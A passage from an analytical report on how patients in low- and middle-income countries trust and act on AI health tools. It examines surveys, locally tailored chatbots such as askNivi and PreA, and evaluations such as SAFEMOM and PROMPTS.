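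The widest survey asked 31,000 adults in 30 countries in August and September 2025. Overall, 58.3% said they would be likely to accept health information generated by AI. The figure was above 75% in China, India, Indonesia and Pakistan, and below 50% in eleven countries, including the UK, France, Canada and Japan. CUNY SPH, which led the survey, gives the main results in *Digital health literacy higher in lower-income countries, 30-country survey finds* (2026), and Rachael Piltch-Loeb's research team published the full paper in *Nature Health*.

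The survey is weak evidence that people accept AI where doctors are scarce. China has many more doctors per head than Pakistan but is in the same group, and across the survey younger and more educated people were more receptive. The survey was online, and although the team weighted each sample to match the country by age, gender, education and region, weighting cannot add the views of people who are offline. None of the 30 countries is low-income by the World Bank's classification, so Uganda, Malawi, Rwanda and Chad are all missing.

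Even among internet users, AI has not replaced doctors as the most trusted source of health information. When the survey asked which source people trusted most, 40.7% named medical providers, 31.2% preferred to compare several sources, and 6.5% named family or friends.

Comparing people within one country avoids some of these problems. In the US, NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care. In June, KFF (2026) found that lower-income Americans were more likely than others to give cost and access barriers as a reason for turning to social media or AI. Wang and colleagues also cite research in which people with no usual source of primary care were more likely to use chatbots.

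Scarcity may therefore affect use more than it affects trust, as the decision rule predicts. A person with no doctor has reason to follow advice that she trusts only a little, but the lack of an alternative does not make the advice any better, and trusting it more for that reason is wishful thinking. A survey that asks whether people would "accept" AI information does not separate use from trust.

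### Stated trust and actual behaviour

Hardly any of these studies observed what people did with the advice. *Consumer and Patient Health Information Seeking With Generative AI Tools* (Alon and Levkovich, 2026) reviewed 27 studies. Nineteen measured whether people intended or were willing to use the tools, four looked at reliance, six looked at whether people checked the answers, and one looked at what they did afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that only seven of their 286 studies documented people using chatbots without a researcher directing them.

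Only one study in Alon and Levkovich's review recorded what people did afterwards, a US survey by Ayo-Ajibola and colleagues. Wardle and colleagues report that about 520 of its 2,406 respondents had used ChatGPT for health information. Among those users, 36% had asked for a referral because of what it told them and 31% had changed their medication. People say they are wary of the technology, yet many of these users acted on its advice. The figures depend on people's memories, and these users chose to turn to ChatGPT, so they are probably keener on it than most.

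The reviews also show that little of the research comes from places with few clinicians. Eight of Alon and Levkovich's 27 studies were American and one was African. The African study, as Saad and Yudkin point out, surveyed Nigerian university students recruited online, and its researchers warned that such a sample over-represents people with good internet access and digital skills.

### Too much trust or too little

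Experimental evidence supports the worry that people trust these tools too much. Zhou and colleagues recruited 500 people online and showed them sample health conversations with an LLM. One group saw only the usual short disclaimer, while the others first read a set of cards explaining the risks. In the disclaimer-only group, people who understood LLMs less trusted them more and were more confident that they knew when to rely on them. The team measured understanding with just two quiz questions, so the measure was rough. The GPT-4o users in the British trial are another example of too much trust, because they were keen on a tool that had not helped them.

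Another worry is that patients will trust the tools too little. Many of the pregnant women in Umuahia doubted that AI was accurate, the African specialists expected mistrust to keep people away, and experiments found chatbots less persuasive than physicians. Supporters can argue that distrust does the most harm where the alternatives are worst, because a woman in a remote area who ignores a tool that is right 60% of the time gives up a real benefit.

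Attitude surveys can't show whether people trust AI health tools too much or too little, because that depends on how often the advice is right. Asiedu and colleagues state that their respondents' ratings do not indicate how accurate the chatbot's reply was, so the 61% who called it fully accurate may have been correct. Ding and Wang tried to measure calibration directly by surveying 546 Chinese adults who had used AI to interpret symptoms. Those who rated the AI's explanations highly also tended to report a well-calibrated view of their illness. But the respondents were rating their own calibration, and participants in the P&P Care trial had rated themselves too generously.

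Knowing how often people follow advice isn't enough either. Suppose a tool gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 60 are right, and that B is 10 and H is 5 as before. Here is what four users would gain in total:

| What the user does | With no alternative (u = 0) | With a clinic in reach (u = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 400 | 400 |
| Follows nothing | 0 | 600 |
| Follows 60 at random (36 right, 24 wrong) | 240 | 480 |
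| Follows 60 chosen well (50 right, 10 wrong) | 450 | 690 |

The last two users follow advice equally often, but one gains far more because that user can tell good advice from bad. Near a clinic, anyone without that skill would do better to ignore the tool. Where there is no alternative, following all the advice comes close to the best result, but only if mistakes do little harm. If each wrong answer set the user back 20, someone who followed everything would lose 200, while the user who chose well would still gain 300.

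This makes Zhou and colleagues' results on warnings rather worrying. Their risk cards lowered trust by nearly half a standard deviation, and cards about health lowered it further. Only people who already understood AI better became more confident about when to rely on the LLM. A warning that lowers trust without helping people choose when to follow advice moves them from following all of it towards following it at random. In the table, that change leaves the woman near a clinic 80 better off and the remote woman 160 worse off.

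In five of the studies that Alon and Levkovich reviewed, users found answers easier to judge when they could see the sources, or could save, revisit and share them. Those features help people who can check the answer elsewhere. Saad and Yudkin argue that when users cannot verify advice, the tool must be safe by default, signalling when it is uncertain and sending people with danger signs to care even if they don't ask the right question.

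## What locally tailored information does for trust

Local tailoring means fitting a tool's content to a place's language, diseases, guidelines, facilities, prices and customs. A chatbot that replies in a woman's own language and gives the price of a malaria test in her town will probably seem more trustworthy to her than one that tells her to call her family physician. Whether she should trust it more depends on how the tailoring affects the advice. Tailoring can make advice more correct, or make correct advice easier to use. But some tailoring only makes the tool feel familiar, which can raise trust in wrong answers as easily as in right ones.

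### What developers can tailor

| What changes | Example | Main effect on the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Language and idiom | A reply in Assamese to a message that mixes Assamese and English | More usable, and more correct if the tool would otherwise misread the question |
| Which diseases are common | Malaria near the top of the list for a feverish child in Uganda | More correct |
| National guidelines | The treatment that the health ministry recommends | Usually more correct, and more usable if clinics stock it |
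| Clinics, drugs and prices | A free clinic that opens on Saturdays | More usable |
| Family and religious customs | Advice for a pregnant woman with diabetes who plans to fast | More correct if the custom affects her health, otherwise more familiar |
| Who delivers the message | A chatbot with a midwife's name | More familiar, unless a midwife also checks the answers |

A tool that misreads a question will answer the wrong one, so language can affect correctness too. But a local language isn't always necessary. allAfrica's *AI Chatbots Can Boost Public Health in Africa* describes a review of African health chatbots that found only one in operation with a measurable public health effect, and that chatbot worked only in English. More than 22,000 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria asked it about COVID-19 vaccines. These users could read English, though, so the chatbot's success is weak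 evidence about people who can't.

Tailoring a tool to local guidelines is easier than tailoring it to local disease rates, because ministries publish the guidelines. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, built a chatbot for nurse-midwives on government-approved guidelines, and state health officials reviewed it before launch, according to India Development Review's *Can AI chatbots fix India's healthcare gap*. But if a guideline is out of date, a tool that follows it can give the same advice as the local nurse and still be wrong.

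Clinic hours and drug prices are the local details a user can most easily check. If a clinic is open during the hours the tool listed, she has good reason to trust the tool's directions next time. She may also start to trust its diagnoses, even though an accurate list of clinics is not evidence of medical accuracy.

Health advice may need to account for local customs for medical reasons as well as out of politeness. Fasting changes the blood sugar of a woman with diabetes, so advice that ignores it may be dangerous. In households like those that Hameed and colleagues studied in Lahore, advice that ignores the husband may never reach the woman. Tailoring advice to people's beliefs is harder. Wang and colleagues cite research in which AI-written corrections of false beliefs about vaccines sometimes backfired among people with stronger pseudoscientific beliefs.

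The messenger's identity usually doesn't change the advice. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, reports on a Zimbabwean WhatsApp chatbot called Nyamukuta, the Shona word for midwife. Its answers would be just as right or wrong under another name, but people do respond to such cues. In *Development of effective messages to promote maternal immunization in Kenya*, which did not involve AI, participants paid particular attention to pictures of relatable women and health workers and of realistic Kenyan clinics, and highly relatable messages shaped positive attitudes.

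### Familiar wording around wrong advice

Locally tailored information can make patients more likely to trust wrong advice. Suppose a pregnant woman tells a chatbot that her face and hands have swollen. The chatbot, which uses a midwife's name and writes in the dialect of her district, replies in a phrase her grandmother would use that this is the heaviness of the last month and will pass. Sudden swelling of the face and hands can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, and the same reply in stiff English might have left her doubtful enough to ask a nurse.

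Awkward wording used to be a rough but useful warning that a tool's advice wasn't tailored to the user's location. One chatbot in the British trial gave a user part of an American phone number, which most people would notice. LLMs can now produce fluent local wording without local knowledge, so fluency has become a much worse guide to whether the advice fits the place.

The nearest evidence on local tailoring and trust comes from Addie and McNealy's *AI-Driven Health Messaging and Epistemic Justice in the Global South*, which compared 120 messages about vaccines and maternal health in Kenya and Nigeria. Health ministries and other organisations produced 80 of them, and two AI systems, ChatGPT and WHO's health assistant S.A.R.A.H., produced the other 40. According to Gavi's *Vaccines and motherhood*, the AI messages contained more cultural references than the human ones, which often kept to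 clinical language, but the AI references were frequently shallow and sometimes inaccurate. Farming metaphors that might suit a village could alienate readers in a city. The slogan "YOUNG, LIT, AND VAXXED!" appeared in one message for young Kenyans about the fear that vaccination harms fertility.

Neither the AI-generated messages nor the official campaigns were better overall. The AI systems produced familiar but faulty wording, while the official campaigns were rigid and left little room for community knowledge. The analysis covers only the texts, and nobody asked Kenyans or Nigerians which messages they believed, so it doesn't show whether readers believe the faulty wording.

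The survey experiment by Asiedu and colleagues suggests that a local label alone can change attitudes, because respondents worried less about privacy when the imaginary organisation collecting health data was local. They may have had good reason, since a local organisation could be easier to hold to account. The experiment measured worry about data, not belief in medical advice.

Familiar local wording can persuade more people to follow a health tool's advice, but this helps them only if the advice does more good than harm overall. Suppose a tool is right 60 times in 100, patients have no other source of care, and following correct advice brings a benefit of 10. People follow half of the advice at random, and friendlier local wording, with the same content, raises that to 80%. If following wrong advice does a harm of 5, the new wording raises the net benefit per 100 pieces of advice from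 200 to 320. If the harm is 20, it increases the net loss from 100 to 160. If the developers instead used local guidelines to make the tool right 80 times in 100, and people still followed half of its advice, the loss of 100 would become a gain of 200.

Supporters of tailoring can fairly reply that familiar wording also gets people to act on good advice they would otherwise have ignored. This matters most for warnings, because a needless trip to the clinic usually does far less harm than false reassurance. Developers therefore have much better reason to use warm local wording in "go to the clinic today" than in "this will pass".

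### How the askNivi chatbot works

The company Nivi runs askNivi, a WhatsApp service that sends pregnant women in several Indian states weekly messages in English, Hindi and Assamese. The service used to follow a script and couldn't answer questions outside it. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that Nivi built with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, a public health non-profit and a hospital. The chatbot answers everyday questions and tells women with worrying symptoms to get care, but it doesn't diagnose or prescribe.

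A message goes through these steps:

1. Software works out whether the message concerns a pregnancy, a woman who has recently given birth or a newborn. If there is no clue, it assumes a pregnancy.
2. Fixed rules look for phrases such as "heavy bleeding". If no rule applies, the software translates the message into English and compares its meaning with 22 descriptions of emergency symptoms.
3. If either check finds danger, the woman gets a reply that experts wrote in advance, telling her to seek care immediately or the same day.
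4. Otherwise the software searches a library of vetted documents, including Indian guidelines, and an LLM writes an answer from the passages it finds.
5. A further check after the LLM has written its answer can still replace it with a warning.

The stage of pregnancy or infancy matters because it can change how urgent a symptom is. A fever of 102°F calls for care that day in a pregnant woman and is an emergency in a newborn in the first weeks. The developers also barred the chatbot from guessing the sex of a fetus, a rule specific to India, where prenatal sex tests are illegal.

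When the team translated questions into English before searching the library, medical correctness and the handling of emergencies got slightly worse, although the replies matched the user's language a little better. Jha and colleagues explain that translation can distort how a woman describes a symptom and how bad it is, so the search now uses her original words. Emergency replies were also only in English at first, so a woman who got her everyday answers in Assamese might not have been able to read the most urgent one.

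Retrieval from local documents had a smaller effect than one might expect. The team had another LLM grade answers to 781 real questions from users, on a scale where 1 is best and 3 is worst:

| | LLM alone | With the document library | With the library and danger checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical correctness | 1.52 | 1.57 | 1.39 |
| Cultural appropriateness | 1.12 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Flagging emergencies | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.12 |

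The library alone made answers fit the culture better but did not make them more correct. Answers became more correct only when the developers added the danger checks, which also made the tool better at flagging emergencies.

In early rounds, the automated grader marked India-specific guidance as wrong and scored fluent but unsupported claims above an honest "I don't know". Showing it the retrieved passages helped a good deal, but its agreement with human experts on correctness was still 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.45. Anyone who tests a localized tool with an automated grader should therefore check that the grader is using the local rules, or it will penalise the tool for following them.

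In the first published test, on 150 messages, the chatbot caught 86.7% of emergencies. A later version was tested on 150 messages in each of three languages and caught 88.5% of emergencies overall, with 91.1% in English, 88.9% in Hindi and 85.6% in Assamese. The gap between English and Assamese is five messages out of 90, which could easily be chance. If real, it would be especially unfortunate because Assam has the highest maternal death rate in India. The chatbot caught 131 of 135 immediate emergencies, but only 108 of 135 problems that needed care the same day.

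In those tests, 90 of every 150 messages were emergencies, far more than in a real inbox. Across the three languages, the chatbot also sent needless warnings for 24 of the 180 harmless messages, or 13%. If 5% of real messages were emergencies, then out of every 1,000 messages the chatbot would catch about 44 of the 50 emergencies and raise about 127 false alarms, so nearly three in four of its warnings would be needless. Women who had paid for unnecessary trips might ignore the next warning, even if it were in good Assamese.

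Noora Health, a non-profit that trains families in Indian district hospitals, faces the same trade-off on a larger scale, with more than 50,000 medical questions a month. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) explains that the charity first prompted an LLM to sort messages using a list of danger signs, and tuned it to miss as few emergencies as possible. It then built a system in which software only extracts the symptoms from a message, and rules do the sorting. Doctors can read the rules and compare them with local guidelines, which they can't do with an LLM's judgement.

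Nivi has also begun a randomized pilot, which since late February 2026 has assigned new users to either the new chatbot or the older question-answering system. Over their first 14 days, 21.4% of the 14,961 people given the new chatbot sent at least one substantive message, compared with 20.2% of the 15,038 given the older system. The new chatbot's users sent 57% more messages on average, including more about specific symptoms. Nearly four in five people in both groups sent no substantive messages, so the silence that Hameed and colleagues found in Lahore is evidently common.

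Jha and colleagues say that more messages don't establish better knowledge, behaviour or health. They don't establish trust either, since someone might write again because the first answer was unclear. Both groups used a service made for Indian women, so the pilot compares free-form conversation with scripted replies, not local content with generic content. In *Building a Maternal Health Chatbot*, Xu, Jha and Gottron say the project still hopes to learn how the design of the conversation influences trust.

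### Training on local conversations

Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on new examples until it imitates them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested fine-tuning in China on recordings of local doctors talking to local patients, and it made the chatbot much worse.

The chatbot, PreA, interviews patients before they see a specialist and writes the specialist a referral report. The team designed it with 209 people from 11 provinces, who tried to provoke bad answers and reported what went wrong. More than half were patients or caregivers, and the rest were nurses, doctors and community health workers. Partly because of their advice, PreA keeps its interviews to eight to ten exchanges, accepts speech, simplifies its language and lets a relative help.

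The team then made a copy and fine-tuned it on 515 recorded consultations from rural clinics and urban health centres in the same provinces. Both versions interviewed 300 virtual patients, played by software. Experts who didn't know which version had written a report scored it out of five:

| | Co-designed chatbot | Same chatbot after training on local conversations |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 4.56 | 3.86 |
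| Diagnosis | 4.67 | 2.47 |
| Choice of tests | 4.23 | 2.21 |

The fine-tuned version failed to give a needed diagnosis in 30% of cases and to suggest needed tests in 39%. It also picked up an unfriendly tone. The recorded consultations were short, averaging between one and a half and four minutes depending on the place, and the model learned to imitate hurried doctors. It often left out the patient's age and sex as well. A doctor can see roughly how old a patient is and doesn't need to say so, which may be why a model trained on the transcripts didn't learn to ask.

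This is a strong warning about one kind of local data. A model that imitates local care will copy its faults, and patients may well find the result familiar. The team also concludes that designing with local people works better than collecting their conversations. But both versions had gone through the same co-design and differed only in the extra training, so the comparison shows that the training did harm, not that co-design helped. Testing the benefit of co-design would have required a third version without it. The team acknowledges that better conversations might make better training material.

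The trial took place at two hospitals in western China, with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. Patients were randomly assigned to use PreA alone, use it with a staff member's help or go straight to the specialist. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who didn't use it. Specialists rated PreA's referral reports at 3.69 out of five for coordinating care, compared with 1.73 for the usual reports, which gave only age and sex. Patients rated ease of communication at 3.99 with PreA and 3.44 without it, and satisfaction at 3.99 with it and 3.41 without. Staff help made no significant difference.

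None of these ratings measures trust in the chatbot. Patients knew whether they had used it, which may have affected their answers. They were also about to see a specialist who could correct its mistakes, so they had little reason to consider whether to rely on it. Because the comparison group had no chatbot, the trial can't separate the value of local design from the value of having any chatbot.

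### What users in Bangladesh wanted explained

In *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth*, Islam, Islam and colleagues had 137 people in Bangladesh check a real symptom or health concern with Ada, WebMD or Symptomate and then describe the experience. Participants wanted to know which symptoms had led to a suggestion, where the information came from and whether clinicians or guidelines supported it. Many saw the apps as a useful first step but preferred a doctor for the final decision. One wrote, "I'd want a doctor to confirm any treatment."

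These explanations differ in how much they help someone catch a mistake. A woman who reads that an app suggested a migraine because her headache came on slowly can correct it if the headache was sudden. She can't check a hospital's logo or a link to a guideline in the same way. An endorsement is useful only if the endorser tests the answers.

Endorsement also doesn't affect everyone the same way. One AI expert the team interviewed thought people trust advice more when a doctor gives it, while another pointed out that many Bangladeshis with little schooling don't trust doctors. The ten clinicians in the study wanted apps to reflect local diseases, drug availability, treatment costs and national guidelines. One said that models trained on Western data wouldn't work because lesions look different in Bangladeshi patients. The Rwandan doctors who graded general-purpose models on written questions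 had fewer concerns, but answering those questions is a different task from reading images.

The users were not typical of Bangladesh. About 88% were undergraduates or recent graduates, two-thirds were under 25, and all had to read English because Islam and colleagues knew of no AI health app in Bangla that explains its reasoning. They suggest that using English lowered trust, which is plausible, but they had no Bangla version to compare. Users rated the apps' explanations 3.65 out of five on average, and the paper treats this score as trust. Recent graduates gave lower scores (3.14) than current students (3.66), which Islam and colleagues attribute to better critical thinking. That explanation is weak, because there were only 14 recent graduates and people with postgraduate degrees gave higher scores than either group.

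### Messages that people liked and didn't act on

A South African trial shows that people can approve of a health service without acting on its advice. In *A Tailored mHealth Intervention for Improving Antenatal Care Seeking and Its Determinants*, Sewpaul, Resnicow and colleagues report on 412 pregnant girls and young women aged 13 to 20 in Cape Town in 2018. About half got text messages from MomConnect, the national service for pregnant women. The rest got Teen MomConnect, an adapted version that covered subjects such as the stigma of teenage pregnancy. It also asked multiple-choice questions, such as why someone had missed an appointment, and tailored its reply to the answer. The messages were prewritten, not generated by AI as in today's chatbots.

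Of the 75 young women who rated the content of the tailored messages, 63 (84%) rated it highly. The tailored group averaged 4.86 clinic visits, almost the same as the other group's 4.79, and ended up slightly less confident about being able to attend appointments.

Tailoring may still be useful despite this result. The team could find usable visit records for only 194 of the 412 participants, and the true difference could plausibly be anything from 0.43 fewer visits to 0.57 more. Most of the tailoring depended on participants' answers, but they answered only 20% of the questions. Among those who explained why they replied late, nearly four in ten said they shared the phone. Earlier research had found that messages like the standard ones raised attendance, so the tailored messages were being compared with a service that probably already worked.

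The comparison group also received South African messages, in a choice of English, Afrikaans or isiXhosa. So the trial tested tailoring to a user's age and replies, not the effect of replacing generic foreign messages with local ones.

### Whether anyone has tested local content alone

| Source | What differed between the groups | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues, pilot | New chatbot or older question-answering system | Messages sent |
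| *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, trial | Chatbot or no chatbot | Length of consultations, ratings of communication and satisfaction |
| The same paper, simulation | Extra training on local conversations or none | Experts' scores for accuracy and completeness |
| Sewpaul and colleagues | Messages tailored to age and replies, or standard ones | Clinic visits, knowledge, attitudes |
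| Islam and colleagues | Which English-language app people used | Ratings of explanations, opinions |

None of these studies gave one group local content and another group the same tool without it. In the other Chinese trial, Li and colleagues also worked with local people on the chatbot, but they varied the video lessons. Much of the belief that tailoring builds trust therefore rests on the opinions of people who make the tools. In *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, Baka, Krischer and colleagues interviewed 21 AI researchers and innovators in 13 countries, who considered cultural and linguistic adaptation critical for trust. The interviewees know the practical problems well, but the study collected no data from users.

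A better experiment would vary wording and content separately. All participants would put the same health problem to the same chatbot. Half would get replies in local idiom and half in plain language, with some right and some wrong replies in each group. Researchers would then record who followed the advice. If local idiom made people follow right and wrong replies equally often, it would only have made the tool more familiar. If checkable details, such as the symptoms behind a suggestion, made people follow right replies more and wrong ones less, they would have improved calibration. Giving wrong advice to ill people would be unethical, so participants would have to work through invented cases, as in the British trial, and learn the right answers afterwards.

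## When users act on the recommended next step

Developers seldom learn whether patients followed a tool's advice, but two large studies of pregnant women and new mothers asked them. Before using Ada Health's symptom checker, 17% of the women in the South African study planned to seek care, and a week later 43% had sought it. In Kenya, a randomized trial of the PROMPTS text service found small gains in routine care and no clear gain in care for dangerous symptoms. The Kenyan trial is much better evidence of a tool's effect, because it compared women at clinics that offered the service with women at clinics that didn't.

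### Planning to go and going

Suppose a pregnant woman opens a symptom checker on Monday because she has a headache. She had planned to wait and see, but the program recommends a clinic visit within two days, and she decides to go on Wednesday. That day nobody can look after her older child, so she stays at home. By Friday the headache is worse, and her sister drives her to hospital.

A survey on Monday would show that the program changed her mind, and another a week later would show that she sought care. Both findings would be true, but the program might have made no difference to whether she went, because her worsening headache could have taken her to hospital on Friday anyway. To find out, researchers need to know what similar women did without the program.

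Most people who plan to stay at home with a symptom mean to do so unless it gets worse. Comparing plans with later actions can therefore show a rise in care-seeking even when the illness itself was the only cause.

### SAFEMOM

MomConnect, the South African health department's messaging service, now works by WhatsApp as well as text message. About 450,000 people use it each month, according to Ada Health's *Enhancing maternal health outcomes*. In 2023 Ada Health and the non-profit Reach Digital Health added Ada's symptom checker to the service.

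*Can Mobile Health Tools Increase Safe Health-Seeking Behaviour?*, published in *Nature Health* in June 2026, describes the SAFEMOM study of this addition. The study enrolled 968 women in May and June 2023. Each woman first said what she planned to do about her symptoms or her child's, then completed Ada's assessment. A follow-up survey a week later asked what she had done. Physicians reviewed a random sample of cases and decided which level of urgency would have been safe and which would have been most appropriate. They compared those ratings with Ada's advice, the women's plans and the women's actions.

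After using Ada, 44.8% of the women changed their plans. Safe decisions rose by 32.1% and appropriate ones by 41.3%. The physicians judged Ada's advice safe in 98.4% of the cases they reviewed.

The last figure is consistent with 181 safe cases out of 184, the size of the panel's sample in the *Supplementary Appendix SAFEMOM study*. With three unsafe cases in a sample that small, the true rate of unsafe cases could be nearly 5%. Triage studies normally count advice as safe if it is urgent enough to avoid harm, so a program that sent every user to hospital would score 100%. The share of advice that was appropriate would be more informative. It was the study's other main outcome, but neither the abstract nor the company's announcements include it.

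Ada Health's study page compares plans with actions. The last row of this table is what remains when the other two are subtracted from 100%:

| | Planned before using Ada | Did within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Sought care at any level | 18.1% | 43.5% |
| Looked after the problem at home | 63.4% | 54.7% |
| Neither | 18.5% | 1.8% |

Far fewer women changed their plans in the other direction. After the assessment, about 11% of those who had planned to seek care, or roughly 20 women, chose to look after themselves instead, while about 250 sought care without having planned to. People may be more willing to believe a warning than a reassurance, as the decision rule predicts. But Ada may also have given more warnings, which is probably appropriate for a tool for pregnant women.

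### Reconciling the published figures

Ada Health has published several versions of these results, and some of them seem to conflict.

The abstract reports that 44.8% of women changed their plans, and this is the better figure to use. Ada Health's *More Than Half of Pregnant Women and Mothers Who Received Treatment* (2026), the press release for the *Nature Health* paper, gives a consistent figure of "nearly 1 in 2", but the company's study page gives one in three without explanation. Ada Health's *Ada launches new collaboration to provide medical advice and care guidance* (2023) also gave 45%, but as the share who changed their "healthcare behavior", so the company had presented a change of plan as a change of action.

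The press release reports a rise from 17% to 43% in the share of participants "who actually sought care", but the 17% had only planned to seek it. A less important discrepancy is that the study page gives the figures as 18.1% and 43.5%. The appendix shows the results both with and without women whose answers were incomplete or unclear, which could easily explain a difference that small.

The study page reports a 90% fall in the share of women who didn't know what to do, while the release reports a fall from nearly one in five to one in 17, or about two-thirds. The 90% figure matches the bottom row of the table, where 18.5% becomes 1.8%. It appears to compare women's plans with what they had done a week later, when almost everyone had either gone to a clinic or stayed at home. The release's figure was measured just after the assessment, so it is the fairer measure of the advice's effect.

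A 32.1% rise in safe decisions and the 41.5% fall in unsafe ones on the study page are consistent with each other if about 56% of decisions were safe before and 74% after. This assumes that both figures describe the same women, which may be wrong. If it is right, about a quarter of the women still made an unsafe choice even though nearly all of the advice was safe, which means many of them didn't follow it.

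According to the abstract, 86.3% of participants faced multiple barriers to care, while the release says roughly 90% faced at least three. The way barriers were defined is a bigger problem than the gap between these figures. The appendix lists nine indicators, five of which are averages for the woman's whole district, such as hospital beds per head. A woman with a job who lived near a good clinic could therefore still count as facing several barriers. Only 9.4% of participants lived more than an hour from a health centre, and only 9.9% would have paid more than 50 rand (about $2.80) to reach one.

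### How much of the change came from the app

The rise from 17% to 43% can't be attributed to Ada, because SAFEMOM had no comparison group. Women tend to open a symptom checker when something has just started to bother them, and some symptoms get worse over the following week. Most participants had also planned to stay at home, so far more of them could switch towards care than away from it.

Some visits had other causes. The appendix's list of what women said they had learned when they sought care includes two cases of labour and one severe accident. About two-thirds of the participants were still pregnant, at 29 weeks on average. Women at that stage have routine appointments every few weeks, so some would have seen a nurse that week without prompting.

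The press release leads with the finding that more than half of the women who received treatment had not planned to seek care. This adds little to the main result, because if 43 women in 100 sought care and only 17 had planned to, at least 26 of the 43, or 60%, had not planned to. The study page makes a much stronger claim, that over half of those who got new treatment "would not have accessed" it without Ada. Nothing in the study supports that, because women who had not planned to seek care might still have done so later without Ada.

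The reported diagnoses also need careful interpretation. The release reports that 84% of the women who received a diagnosis had a newly identified condition, but the most common diagnosis was influenza, with 25 cases, and influenza is nearly always new. The release also describes 19 women with "hypertensive disorders of pregnancy", seven of whom went into hospital. The appendix lists 19 women who reported hypertension but doesn't state how many were pregnant. Seven hospital stays are serious either way, and the tool was valuable if it prompted even one of them, but nobody can tell how many it prompted.

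Loss to follow-up could also matter. The abstract, appendix and company announcements don't state how many of the 968 women answered the survey a week later. If only 60% answered, and 17% of the rest sought care, matching the share who had planned to, the true share seeking care would be about 33% instead of 43%.

Interviewers also phoned 99 of the women. When asked what they had done after using the symptom checker, 62 first mentioned getting medical help, a much higher share than in the one-week survey. The calls may have come later than the survey, or the women willing to talk may have been more motivated. People also tend to tell interviewers that they did the sensible thing.

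The participants were not typical MomConnect users. They had to be adults with WhatsApp who could complete the assessment in English, although MomConnect sends messages in South Africa's 11 official languages, according to ITU's *MomConnect*. About 65% were expecting or caring for a first child, compared with 29% of MomConnect's other active users. First-time mothers in South Africa seem keen to check symptoms on a phone, but none of the women expecting a first child in the Lahore study used the chatbot on their own.

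Ada Health sponsored the study. The company registered it in January 2025, 17 months after it ended, according to the registry record that Syfrah (2025) republished. The record classes the study as observational and lists changes in care-seeking as a secondary outcome. Because the company registered the study late, there was no public plan against which to check the choice of figures, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

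MomConnect could have run a randomized study without much difficulty by offering the symptom checker to half of its users first and to the rest a month later, then surveying both groups. Nivi's pilot in India showed that a messaging service can randomly assign tens of thousands of users in a few weeks.

### The PROMPTS trial

*Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a cluster-randomized trial in 40 Kenyan health facilities, most of them government hospitals. The team randomly chose which facilities would offer PROMPTS. They assigned whole facilities because women normally join the service at a clinic, and women in the same waiting room might share the messages.

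In late 2021, field staff recruited 6,139 pregnant women, 3,140 of them at facilities that offered PROMPTS. Interviewers phoned the women near the end of pregnancy and again seven to eight weeks after the birth. They reached 92% of eligible women the first time and 90% the second. At facilities that offered PROMPTS, 85% of women reported getting messages with pregnancy advice, compared with 9% at the other facilities.

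Women on PROMPTS got 10 to 40 messages a month during pregnancy and about 10 a month afterwards. At the time, software answered about 86% of the questions they texted and passed the rest to staff, who replied to the most urgent within a minute. The trial tested the messages, reminders and helpdesk together, so it can't show how much the AI contributed.

Vatsa and colleagues grouped the outcomes into six domains and combined the measures in each into one score:

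| Domain | Gain in standard deviations | An example (facilities without PROMPTS, then with it) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.08 | Questions on danger signs in pregnancy answered correctly: 67%, 71% |
| Preparation for birth | 0.08 | Preparations made, such as packing a bag: 1.33, 1.49 |
| Routine care | 0.07 | Women who had the recommended postnatal visits: 41%, 48% |
| Newborn care | 0.09 | Mothers who often talked or sang to the baby: 82%, 88% |
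| Content of postnatal care | 0.06 | Mothers whom a clinician examined: 54%, 61% |
| Care for danger signs | 0.04 (not significant) | Mothers who sought care for a danger sign after birth: 14%, 16% |

A standard deviation measures how widely women's scores vary. A gain of 0.08 standard deviations puts the average woman offered PROMPTS above about 53% of the women at the other facilities, compared with 50% if PROMPTS had no effect. That is a small effect, though it includes the 15% who didn't report getting any messages. Adjusting for that would raise the gains by about 31%, to roughly 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations.

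Small effects can still be worth having when the service is cheap. Jacaranda Health, which runs PROMPTS, says it costs 74 cents per woman for the whole time she uses it. At that price, offering it to 100 women costs at most $74 and gets about seven more of them the recommended postnatal visits. That is roughly $10 for each extra woman, which few health programmes can match if the gain is real.

The strength of the evidence for these gains depends somewhat on the statistical model. The trial randomly assigned facilities rather than individual women, so its 6,139 women made up only 40 independent units. The figures above come from a model that adjusts for differences between the women and between the facilities. In a simpler model without most of those adjustments, the gains were almost the same size but less certain, and only those in knowledge and newborn care remained statistically significant.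 The direction was the same in all six domains, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

Every outcome was also self-reported, and the women knew whether they had received the messages. A woman who had read that babies should sleep on their backs could tell an interviewer that hers did, even if it didn't. That would inflate the newborn care score in particular, but it seems less likely to make her report a postnatal visit that never happened.

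### Danger signs

PROMPTS was meant to get women to hospital when something went wrong. NPR reports that delays in seeking care contribute to almost a third of maternal deaths in Kenya. One message listed symptoms such as a headache that won't go away and told the woman to go to the nearest hospital immediately. Even so, the gain in the danger-sign score was too small to distinguish from zero.

The estimate was also too imprecise to rule out a gain similar to the others, with a plausible range from a tiny loss to a gain of 0.08 standard deviations. Among the separate measures, care for the mother's danger signs after birth rose by 2.1 percentage points.

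Vatsa and colleagues' measure may have hidden some of the effect, because the percentages cover all the women surveyed, including those who never had a danger sign and so had nothing to act on. If a fifth of the mothers had a danger sign after the birth, a rise of 2.1 percentage points across all the women would amount to about 10 points among those mothers.

Vatsa and colleagues suggest that women pay less attention to the messages once they have a newborn. They point out that more than half of the women at facilities without PROMPTS already sought care for a danger sign in pregnancy. They add that earlier research found it difficult to improve care for illness in mothers without wider support such as home visits.

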